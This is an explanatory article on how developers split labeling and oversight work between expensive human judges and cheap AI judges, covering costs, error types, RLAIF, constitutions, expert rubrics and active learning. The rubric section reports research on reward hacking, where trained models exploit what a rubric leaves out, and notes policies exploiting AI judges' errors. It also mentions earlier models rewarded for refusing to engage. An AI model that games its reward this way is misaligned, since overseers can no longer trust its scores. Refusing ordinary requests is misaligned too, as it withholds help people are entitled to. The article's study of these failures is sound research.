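# Dividing Oversight Between Costly Human Judgments and Cheap AI Judgments

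## What human and AI judgments cost, and how their errors differ

Training and supervising a large language model requires many judgments about its behavior, such as whether one answer is better than another, whether a response is harmful, or whether a proposed action is safe. Until about 2023, people made nearly all of these judgments. Developers now often have another language model score, compare or approve outputs instead. Such a model is called an AI judge, and each judgment recorded by a person or an AI judge is called a label. AI labels are usually much cheaper and faster to get than human labels, but they contain different kinds of errors, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide which judgments people should make.

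### Where the judgments enter

Many labels are used to train language models, and the standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026) breaks it into three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Then they adjust the first model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well. When an AI judge makes the comparisons, the same procedure is called RLAIF.

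The reward model has to turn "A is better than B" into a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives the usual formula. The probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are their scores. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Developers also penalize the policy for drifting far from its starting point, because it can otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

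Evaluating a finished model also requires labels. They are used to compute a statistic, such as the share of responses that are harmful, so errors in the labels can make the statistic wrong. According to Lambert, AI judges are more common in evaluation than in training because so many people run evaluations and few of them could pay for human labels or wait for them.

The last use of judgments is to approve a model's actions while it works. Suppose an AI agent writes a bug fix, runs some tests and submits the change. A reviewer must decide whether the fix is good and whether it contains a security hole, perhaps by reading everything the agent did. The agent may have to wait for the decision. A single error can do more harm here than in training a reward model, where one wrong label among thousands has little effect, because one wrong approval can let a harmful action through.

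### What a judgment costs

As of 2026, Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the cost of an AI label at under $0.01, a ratio of at least a hundred. The ratio was about eleven at 2023 prices, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated $0.67 for a human and $0.06 for an AI to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The human estimate applies Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words to 304 words of reading. The AI estimate applies GPT-4's rates to 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, then doubles the result because the AI judged each pair in both orders.

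Lambert's AI figure uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as its example. The strongest judges cost more. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in November 2026. At those rates, the label that Lee and colleagues priced would cost about 1.8 cents, or about 9 cents if the judge wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict.

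Long material raises the price further. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge cost $0.27 per report. An AI judgment can even cost more than a human one. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways of labeling the opinions in a text. With a budget of 10,000 tokens per example, a model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most $0.0025 per example, but GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36, more than a single crowdworker's label.

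The price of human judgments varies even more, mostly with how much a person has to read and know. Short texts that anyone can judge are cheap to label. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers earning £9 an hour labeled TikTok comments for hate speech, at about eighty times the price of GPT-5.2's labels. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) prices a similarly small task, judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Quality control raises the cost. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers paid every crowdworker but kept only some of the answers, which more than doubled the cost of a usable label.

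Expert judgment is expensive. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 practicing lawyers judge AI-written legal work and valued their time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they were recruited. Some of the lawyers worked pro bono, so these rates are assigned values, not actual payments. An oncologist's labeling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and some tasks take several hours.

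| Judgment | Human price | Human time | AI price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a comment hateful? | $0.083 | not given | $0.001 | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
| Is a passage relevant? | $0.10 | 30 seconds | about $0.0005 | *Completing Missing Annotation* |
| Is "they" singular or plural? | $0.41; $0.93 if usable | 36–72 seconds | not given | *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* |
| Which legal document is better? | $4–$32 | 1.9 minutes (median) | not given | Yang and colleagues |
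| How does a legal document score on a rubric? | $10–$79 | 4.7 minutes (median) | not given | Yang and colleagues |

Wages in the labeling industry fit Lambert's range. The median advertised rate for AI training work was $50 an hour on December 5, 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). At that rate, a two-minute comparison costs about $1.70 before the vendor's margin. Rates vary widely between platforms, though. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US applicants, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another.

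Cheap AI labels have not eliminated demand for highly paid human workers. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a startup that sells training data, had a stated average rate of $86 an hour in January 2026 and was paying experts about $2 million a day. By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

Developers also wait longer for labels than the minutes in the table suggest. According to Lambert, a typical small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and provides weekly deliveries for six weeks, and much of the early data is wasted while the buyer and vendor work out the instructions. Developers must book specialists in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Delay is especially harmful in RLHF because the most useful comparisons are between responses from the current policy, and the policy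 may have changed by the time the labels arrive.

### Noise and bias

If human and AI labels were equally good, we could choose between them on price alone. For some purposes they nearly are. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, training on AI labels worked about as well as training on human ones. But labels can be wrong in two ways. Noise is random error, such as when a tired reader marks down a good summary that they would have passed the next day. It averages out over many labels. Bias is error in a consistent direction, such as when a reader always favors the longer summary, and more labels from that reader won't remove it.

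Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, write this down exactly. Average k labels, and the expected squared error is

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

where V is the variance of a single label and γ is the correlation between different labelers' random errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. If γ is 0.2, a fifth of the original variance remains however many labelers join in. People who share a culture, or a set of misleading instructions, make some of the same mistakes.

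As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as high-noise and low-bias, and AI preference data as low-noise and high-bias.

Human labels are noisy on hard tasks. Yang and colleagues generated legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and a single comparison by a lawyer favored the intended better document only 67% of the time. Pooling the lawyers' comparisons for each task averaged out much of this noise, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. Human labels are much less noisy on narrow questions. The PhD-level annotators in *DRBench Pro*, who only had to decide whether a report met a stated criterion, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

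The weaker part of the claim about people is that their judgments have low bias. Yang and colleagues also had lawyers judge pairs of documents again after reversing which one was longer, and estimated that about two-thirds of the preference for the better documents was associated with length. They do not call all of this bias, because good legal work may need more words. Lambert himself lists several preferences that human labelers pass on to models, including those for flattery, length and certain formatting.

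Amin and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they had a target to measure against. For each of 120 online comments, at least 50 members of a group had said whether they personally found it toxic. Other people and several GPT models then estimated what share of the group would say so. The people consistently guessed too low and were more biased than the models. A single AI estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels from group members. Estimating a group's opinion is a special task that suits a model trained on the writing of millions of people, but the result is still a counterexample to any general rule that people are the less biased judges.

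AI judges can be noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models the same 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict, and on one question 56% did. The test was severe because the models were older and the paired responses were chosen to be close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two responses between trials, so some of the flipping probably reflects a preference for one position rather than randomness. This noise is cheap to remove. On average, a majority vote over eleven repeats was enough to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability, which costs eleven cents at a cent per repeat.

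Repeating a question does not remove an AI judge's consistent biases. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the options in each pair, the largest judge they tested picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. Asking in both orders and averaging the results is a simple remedy for this bias. Other biases are harder to remove. Lambert cites evidence that AI judges prefer their own responses to those of other models, and Yagubyan found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

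So the rule of thumb seems about half right. People's judgments are noisy on difficult material, but they can also be biased, sometimes more than a model's. The remaining difference is that a hundred people have partly different judging habits, some of which cancel out, while a hundred thousand labels from one AI judge all reflect the same habits.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has $1,000 to measure how often a model's outputs are bad, and the true rate is 10%. A human label costs $2 and is always correct. An AI label costs $0.01, but the AI judge misses 20% of bad outputs and flags 5% of good ones as bad.

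The money buys either 500 human labels or 100,000 AI labels. With the human labels, the standard error of the estimated rate, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points. With the AI labels, it is 0.1 points. But in every 100 outputs, the AI judge flags on average 8 of the 10 bad ones and 4.5 of the 90 good ones, so the estimated rate is 12.5%. That is 2.5 points too high, and another million AI labels would not correct this, though they would reduce the random error.

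For very small budgets, however, the AI judge is the better choice. $100 buys 50 human labels, which give a standard error of 4.2 points, well above the AI judge's 2.5. The human sample becomes more accurate at about 144 labels, which cost $288.

The size of the bias depends on the true rate. If that rate is p, the AI judge reports 0.05 + 0.75p, which is exactly right when 20% of outputs are bad. When 2% are bad, it reports 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. An AI judge that looked accurate on an early, badly behaved model can therefore overstate the rate of bad outputs from a later, better one. Comparisons are less distorted. If the true rate falls from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls from 12.5% to 8.75%, which understates the improvement but gets its direction right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a set of human labels as essential for correcting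 this kind of error.

This comparison depends mostly on the assumption that people are always correct. If each person errs at random on 5% of cases, in either direction, the human sample gives an estimate of 14%, which is worse than the AI judge's. These errors do not cancel, because there are nine good outputs to flag wrongly for every bad one to miss. Having three people label each case and taking the majority lowers the estimate to 10.6%, if their errors are independent. But each case then costs $6, so the $1,000 budget covers only 166 cases and the standard error rises to 2.4 points. This makes the two methods roughly equal in accuracy at that budget.

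### Quality against cost

Research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to judge AI systems even as they grow more capable, often concerns actions too subtle for any person to understand. Limited reviewing time is a more ordinary difficulty and probably matters sooner. A competent engineer with enough time could work out whether the agent's bug fix was sound, but nobody can spend that long on each of a hundred thousand fixes. The developer has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a flaw the reviewers can catch.

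Oversight can be plotted as a curve showing the best quality of judgment available at each cost per action. A new way of dividing the work between people and AI judges is useful if, somewhere on the curve, it gives better judgments for the same money or equally good ones for less, even if it doesn't help everywhere. In the worked example, uncorrected AI labels are the better choice below $288 and the worse one above it.

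If checking an action would take the project's whole budget, nobody will check it, so at that extreme "too expensive" is the same as "impossible." Most oversight is far from that extreme. Delay also has to be counted, because a process may produce plenty of labels and still deliver them too late for an agent waiting for approval or a policy in the middle of training.

Cheap labels are not always the best choice. Larger models may learn more from each label, in which case the best plan could be to buy far fewer labels and spend far more on each. A lawyer charging $1,000 an hour would make 31 comparisons for the $1,000 that pays for 100,000 AI labels.

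There are five main views on how to divide the work:

- AI judges should do the labeling, and people should write the rules that the judges apply.
- People should label the training examples from which a model stands to learn the most, an approach called active learning.
- The AI judge's verdict should stand when the judge is confident, and the remaining cases should go to a stronger model or a person, a step called escalation.
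- AI judges should label everything, while people label a random sample (an audit sample) that serves to measure and correct the AI judges' errors.
- People should remain the judges, with AI assistance that makes each human judgment better or faster.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. The first is whether an AI judge is less confident on the cases it gets wrong. Escalation depends on this, whereas a random sample catches mistakes the judge was confident about as well as those it was unsure about. The second is how AI labels affect a reward model once a policy has been trained hard against its scores. If the policy learns to exploit the AI judge's consistent errors, leaving the labeling to AI judges is riskier than one would expect from the error rates. The third is whether people judge well on the cases sent to them. Active learning and escalation both tend to send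 people the hard cases, where the worked example's assumption that the labeler is always correct is least realistic.

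## Having AI judges label and people write the rules

One way to divide the work is to have AI judges do all the labeling and people write the instructions the judges follow. The case for this is that a person comparing responses for an hour produces perhaps thirty labels, each about one pair, while a rule written in that hour affects every verdict the judge gives under it, and those may number in the millions. If the developer's aims change, the judge can also relabel everything under a new rule, while old human labels still reflect the old aims.

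Rules are also easier to read than large sets of labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) noted in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF typically used at least tens of thousands of human labels, and that nobody could feasibly summarize what a model learned from so many.

### How RLAIF works

Lee and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. In their summarization task, the judge's prompt contains instructions, optionally a few worked examples, and then the Reddit post and the two summaries. The short version of the instructions is just to pick the better summary, while the long version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much as a guide for human raters would. The judge first writes out its reasoning, then receives a second prompt that includes this reasoning and gives a verdict of "1" or "2".

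A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the developer can take the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to 1. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.06, the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.1. Researchers call this pair a soft label. It shows how close the decision was, which a bare verdict for summary 1 would not.

Next, the developer gives the judge the same pair in the opposite order and averages the two results. If summary A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its final label is 0.7.

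The reward model then learns to reproduce these labels. Its two scores imply a probability q that A is better, through the formula given earlier, and training minimizes

−[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

where p is the soft label. This is lowest when q equals p, so a label of 0.7 pulls the gap between the scores toward ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A hard label of 1 would keep pushing the gap wider without limit.

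Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. But when the judge reasoned before labeling, its written reasoning usually settled on one answer, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. They had to clamp these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which discards most of the information about the judge's confidence.

The last step, reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores, is the same as in RLHF.

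Lee and colleagues also tried skipping the reward model. While the policy trains, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. This avoids a weakness of the standard procedure, in which the reward model learns from the early policy's responses and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. But the developer must run the judge on every response during training. In the standard procedure the judge labels each pair only once, so the developer can afford a larger judge.

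### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee and colleagues ran the main early comparison of AI and human labels, using Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023. They used the largest model as the judge and the smallest as the policy, training one copy on AI labels and another on human labels. People then ranked both policies' responses against those of a baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, people instead marked each response as harmful or harmless. Three people judged each of about 2,000 sets of responses. Because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, the researchers also estimated what the results would have been at equal length.

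| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless responses (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Harmless responses, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

On the first two tasks, the differences between AI and human labels were not statistically significant. On harmlessness, AI labels did significantly better.

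Training on a mixture of human and AI labels did not beat training on human labels alone, even though the two kinds of label may contain different errors. For summaries, a policy trained on both kinds won 71% of comparisons with the baseline, against 74% for a policy trained only on human labels in the same experiment. After adjusting for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. The unadjusted difference was not statistically significant, and raters showed no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly, so this is weak evidence that the AI labels did harm and better evidence that they added little. The human dataset already held 92,000 comparisons, so random error in the labels was probably no longer the main problem. Lee and colleagues suggest using far more AI labels than human ones, or starting with AI labels and moving to human ones, but they tested neither.

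These tasks also suited the judge. On summaries, it agreed with human labels 78% of the time, while people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. Equal results are less surprising when the judge is about as good as another person. We also can't learn much from them about legal or medical work, where Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard.

The written instructions had little effect here. The long version raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and lowered it slightly on helpful dialogue. The judge's standard for a good summary came mostly from its training. Small gains may still be worth having. The best prompt combined the long instructions with written reasoning, and the judge's agreement with people was only 1.9 points higher with it than with the simplest prompt. Yet people preferred the policy trained with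 the best prompt to the one trained with the simplest in 59% of comparisons, though that result comes from a single pair of policies.

### Written constitutions

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had already tried a version of the idea that used no human labels of harmful outputs. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, which they called a constitution. Under one principle, the judge chooses what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

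In the first stage of training, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful behavior, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. It then criticized and rewrote each answer several times, each time under a randomly chosen principle, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, RLAIF, an AI judge compared 182,831 pairs of responses, each under one randomly chosen principle, and the reward model learned from these labels. It also learned from 135,296 comparisons that people had labeled for helpfulness.

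Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels of harmlessness, but the comparison was not entirely fair. The people who made those labels were told to pick the more harmless response, and they often rewarded a refusal to engage. By the final test, Anthropic wanted a model that explained its objections, and it told the crowdworkers to prefer responses that did so when both were equally harmless. The model trained on human labels was therefore rated lower partly because its labelers had followed the older instructions.

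But the approach also makes it cheaper to redo labels when the rules change. Anthropic's human labels went out of date when it changed its mind about evasive answers. At the prices given earlier, an AI judge could redo all 182,831 comparisons for under $2,000, while people would charge more than $180,000.

Lambert reports that Anthropic still uses the method to train its Claude models, with an updated constitution, and has experimented with principles drafted by outside groups. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and has trained reasoning models to consult its written safety policies. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes having a document that people can read as one of the main differences between this method and RLHF.

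### Expert rubrics

A principle about wisdom and politeness doesn't help much in deciding whether a medical answer is correct, so developers use a rubric, a checklist of what a good response to a particular prompt should contain. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, an AI judge grades responses against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, and the test has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

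Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such checklists into a training signal. The judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where c is the mark for each criterion and w is its weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake have a weight of 0.9.

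One of their examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, an optional one, and one about the risk of overcorrection, with a total weight of 5.3. A response that met every criterion except the safe dose would still score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, which seems far too high for an answer that could hurt the patient.

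Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. They used these ratings to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows how the results varied with the information the judge had during training.

| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | Trained model's score |
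|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| An AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The test also used physicians' rubrics, which may favor models trained on rubrics. But in a separate experiment on science questions, models trained on rubrics also scored higher on a multiple-choice test than models trained on unaided ratings, by a relative 7% or so.

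The gain from rubrics is much larger than what Lee and colleagues got from longer instructions, probably because a rubric for one prompt contains facts the judge may lack, such as the safe dose, while a general definition of accuracy adds little for a capable judge. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, one generic checklist for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Rubrics helped small judges the most, so they may let a developer use a cheaper judge.

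AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write rubrics, or criteria for good work, according to an investigation quoted on the research blog beSpacific. Reinforcement learning works very well on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Rubrics are attractive mainly because they extend it to work that no program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which using automatic checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

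The Chinese lab StepFun does something similar. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its report on the model of that name, says that checkable tasks each have an automatic checker. For other tasks, an AI judge compares each response with a fixed reference response and penalizes excessive length. For research reports the model writes, a judge with a rubric gives verdicts of satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.

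Human labels are still in use, though. Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first but expects larger operations to add human data eventually. He writes that much of the industry regards human data as a major technical advantage.

### What a rubric costs per output

Suppose an expert spends $50 worth of time on a rubric, and an AI judge uses it to grade 10,000 outputs. The rubric costs half a cent per output. If running the judge costs another cent per output, each grade costs 1.5 cents, compared with $1 or more for a grade from a person.

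Whether one rubric can cover 10,000 outputs depends on how general it is. Each of Anthropic's 16 principles covered about 11,400 comparisons. But a rubric written for a single prompt applies only to responses to that prompt, and Gunjal and colleagues generated 16 responses each time a prompt came up in training. At that rate, a $50 rubric would have cost $3.13 per output after one pass through the data. It would take 51 outputs, or four passes, to become cheaper than a person charging $1 per grade, and 625 passes to reach half a cent per output. Generic rubrics spread their cost over more outputs, but they worked less well.

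Fifty dollars may also be too low. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers, and at that rate $50 buys seven and a half minutes. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project in which several hundred people each wrote a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. One writer had first seen such work advertised at $45 an hour and up, so three hours would cost at least $135 before the review.

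An AI judgment can also cost more than a cent. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) found that using a large model to grade a long research report against a full rubric would take dozens of calls, which was too slow and expensive for training. The developers had a strong model grade a set of reports and trained a cheaper judge to imitate it.

The half-cent figure also makes human labels look a little too expensive, because in RLHF people don't grade every output by hand either. It would be fairer to ask whether $50 is better spent on one rubric or on 50 human comparisons at $1 each. Rubrics for 3,500 prompts would cost $175,000, enough for 175,000 comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues did not test rubrics against a reward model trained on human comparisons, so their results don't show which is the better use of the money.

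### Who writes the rules

In the HealthBench experiment, AI-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as physicians' rubrics. If that holds elsewhere, experts may make better use of their time by writing or approving a good answer and letting a model write the rubric. AI-written rubrics were clearly worse without reference answers, so they still depended on the expert knowledge in those answers.

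Other researchers have had AI models write the rubrics too. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a study of false statements in long answers, used rubrics written by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers chose that pair after a pilot on 75 questions, in which the two models' combined rubrics covered the content of answers from a varied set of models. *Open Rubric System* (2026) uses a single explicit set of general rules to govern how a model adapts a rubric to each pair of responses. With a system like that, people could write the general rules and leave the rubrics to the model.

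*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) returns to human labels, using them to train a model to write rubrics that a judge applies. The model is rewarded when a rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected.

People may still be better than AI at predicting a model's mistakes. In one test by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the AI-written criteria about common mistakes made no difference to the trained model's score. They suggest the criteria were not specific enough, because predicting a model's errors often takes human intuition and expertise.

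### Gaps in the rules

The main objection is that no set of rules covers everything, so the judge has to fill the gaps itself. Anthropic's principle leaves the judge to decide what a wise and ethical person would say. The bicarbonate rubric is far more specific, but it has no criterion against extra advice. A response could meet all seven criteria, also recommend a dangerous drug, and still get a perfect score from the weighted sum.

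A better judge may not help when the rules are incomplete, because it may only apply them more faithfully. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that even with stronger judges, a model could learn to exploit what a rubric left out. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

A judge that rates the whole response after reading the rubric can use its own ideas to notice the dangerous drug, which may be part of why that method beat the weighted sum. But the developer is then relying on the judge's values and knowledge as well as the written rules, and can't tell from the rules how the judge will handle cases they don't mention.

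Defenders of the approach reply that people can find and fix a bad rule much more easily than a bad pattern in thousands of labels. For example, when Bai and colleagues trained models for too long, the models became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the models' behavior seemed to improve. To get the same change from human labels, they would have had to write new instructions for the crowdworkers and pay for new comparisons.

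Some of this revision can be automated. *AMARIS* (2026) uses a model to examine outputs during training, identify rubric flaws that may be encouraging bad behavior, and propose specific changes. If answers are getting longer, for example, the model might trace the problem to a criterion that rewards verbosity and suggest a penalty. One set of criteria stays fixed while another can change.

The reply is convincing for faults that somebody has noticed, such as stock phrases, but a wrong dose in a fluent medical answer is harder to spot. Revising a rule also does not guarantee that the judge will apply it as intended, so a developer needs people to check at least some of the judge's verdicts under the new rule. Bai and colleagues assessed their rewritten principles by reading outputs and did not measure the improvement.

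## Choosing which training examples people should label

In active learning, people still label training data, but only a small, carefully chosen part of it. The argument is that most comparisons are easy, and many of the others resemble ones the model has already learned from.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with the reference labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two agreed about 75% of the time, so about three in four human labels would have repeated an AI label that costs about a cent. If a developer could find the other quarter in advance, it could pay people for about 40,000 labels instead of 161,000.

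Supporters of active learning hope to need even fewer labels, because a reward model that learns from one correction should also get similar pairs right.

### Rules for picking examples

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair whose outcome the reward model finds hardest to predict. If p is the predicted probability that response A is better, the usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy

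H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, and 0 when the model is certain.

Another rule is to pick the pair on which the predictions of several reward models vary most. The developer trains these models on the same labels, each from a different random starting point. Christiano and colleagues used this rule in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which introduced the basic method behind RLHF for language models.

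Expected information gain combines the two ideas. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, give it as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

H(average of p₁ … p_M) − average of H(p₁) … H(p_M)

The table applies all three rules to predictions from four reward models.

| Predicted probability that A is better | Entropy of the average | Variance | Information gain |
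|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

Uncertainty sampling treats the first two pairs as equally useful. But all four models predict a toss-up on the first pair, so a label would be close to random. On the second, two of the models must be badly wrong, and a label would help show which.

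The choice of rule matters. Zhou and Biyik tried all three with five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, and only information gain did about as well as random selection, or better, with all five.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling near-ties, but only those the model can't yet call. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

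D − |estimated score gap|

where D is the margin of error on the gap. Suppose the model estimates one gap at 2.0, give or take 1.5, and another at 0.2, give or take 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but A wins anywhere in its range, so the rule gives it −0.5. The second could go either way and gets 0.4, so people label that one.

They also work out an example in which their rule saves many labels. Suppose a model has to learn the winners of 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. A rule that always requests a label for the comparison with the least precise estimate uses about as many labels on each easy comparison as on the hard one, so the total is proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. Under their rule, the total is proportional to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, but the difference is still large.

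Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) found similar results in a simulation. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, they gave 100 items hidden scores and tried to recover the scores from noisy comparisons. Their best method chose pairs with a high value of p(1 − p), which ranks pairs in the same order as entropy. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the standard method with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it. However, a formula produced every answer from the same hidden scores, so the simulated labelers made random errors but never had different tastes. Ranking 100 fixed items is also easier than training a reward model to score responses it has never seen.

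### RLTHF step by step

RLTHF, short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, is a method for finding an AI judge's mistakes. Xu and colleagues start with a random quarter of the dataset, and GPT-4o labels every pair in it. They train a reward model on these labels and then use it to score the same pairs. For each pair they calculate

Δ = score of the response GPT-4o chose − score of the response it rejected

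Most of the AI labels are right, so the reward model mainly learns the patterns behind the right ones. A wrong label tends to contradict those patterns, which makes Δ small or negative.

The researchers then sort the pairs by Δ and look for two sharp bends in the curve. Labels above the upper bend are mostly correct, and those below the lower bend are the least reliable. If the upper bend is at 1.2, the method flips labels with a Δ below −1.2 without human review, because the reward model's scores contradict these labels as strongly as they support the most trusted ones. People then label pairs from −1.2 upward until they have labeled 4% of the pairs in the quarter.

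The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the more trustworthy AI labels. This cycle repeats. Early rounds leave out many of the doubtful pairs in the middle, and later rounds include more of them. The final reward model then labels the full dataset, and the researchers train a policy on those labels using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

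Each round takes human labels for 1% of the full dataset. Xu and colleagues report matching full human labeling with 6% of the labels on HH-RLHF (about 9,700) and 7% on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries (about 6,500). But people labeled about one in four pairs within the starting quarter of the data, a share close to GPT-4o's error rate. Choosing which pairs people labeled therefore reduced human labeling by about a factor of four, and having the reward model label the other three-quarters of the data reduced it by about another factor of four.

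The reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. These gains required more than choosing the right pairs. In a separate experiment on HH-RLHF, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. A few thousand corrections apparently have little effect if the wrong AI labels stay in the training data.

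To test the policies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their responses with those of the same model before preference training.

| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The policies trained with RLTHF beat those trained on human labels alone. But with about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, a two-point difference is near the limit of what chance could produce, so it is safer to conclude that the RLTHF policies are about as good.

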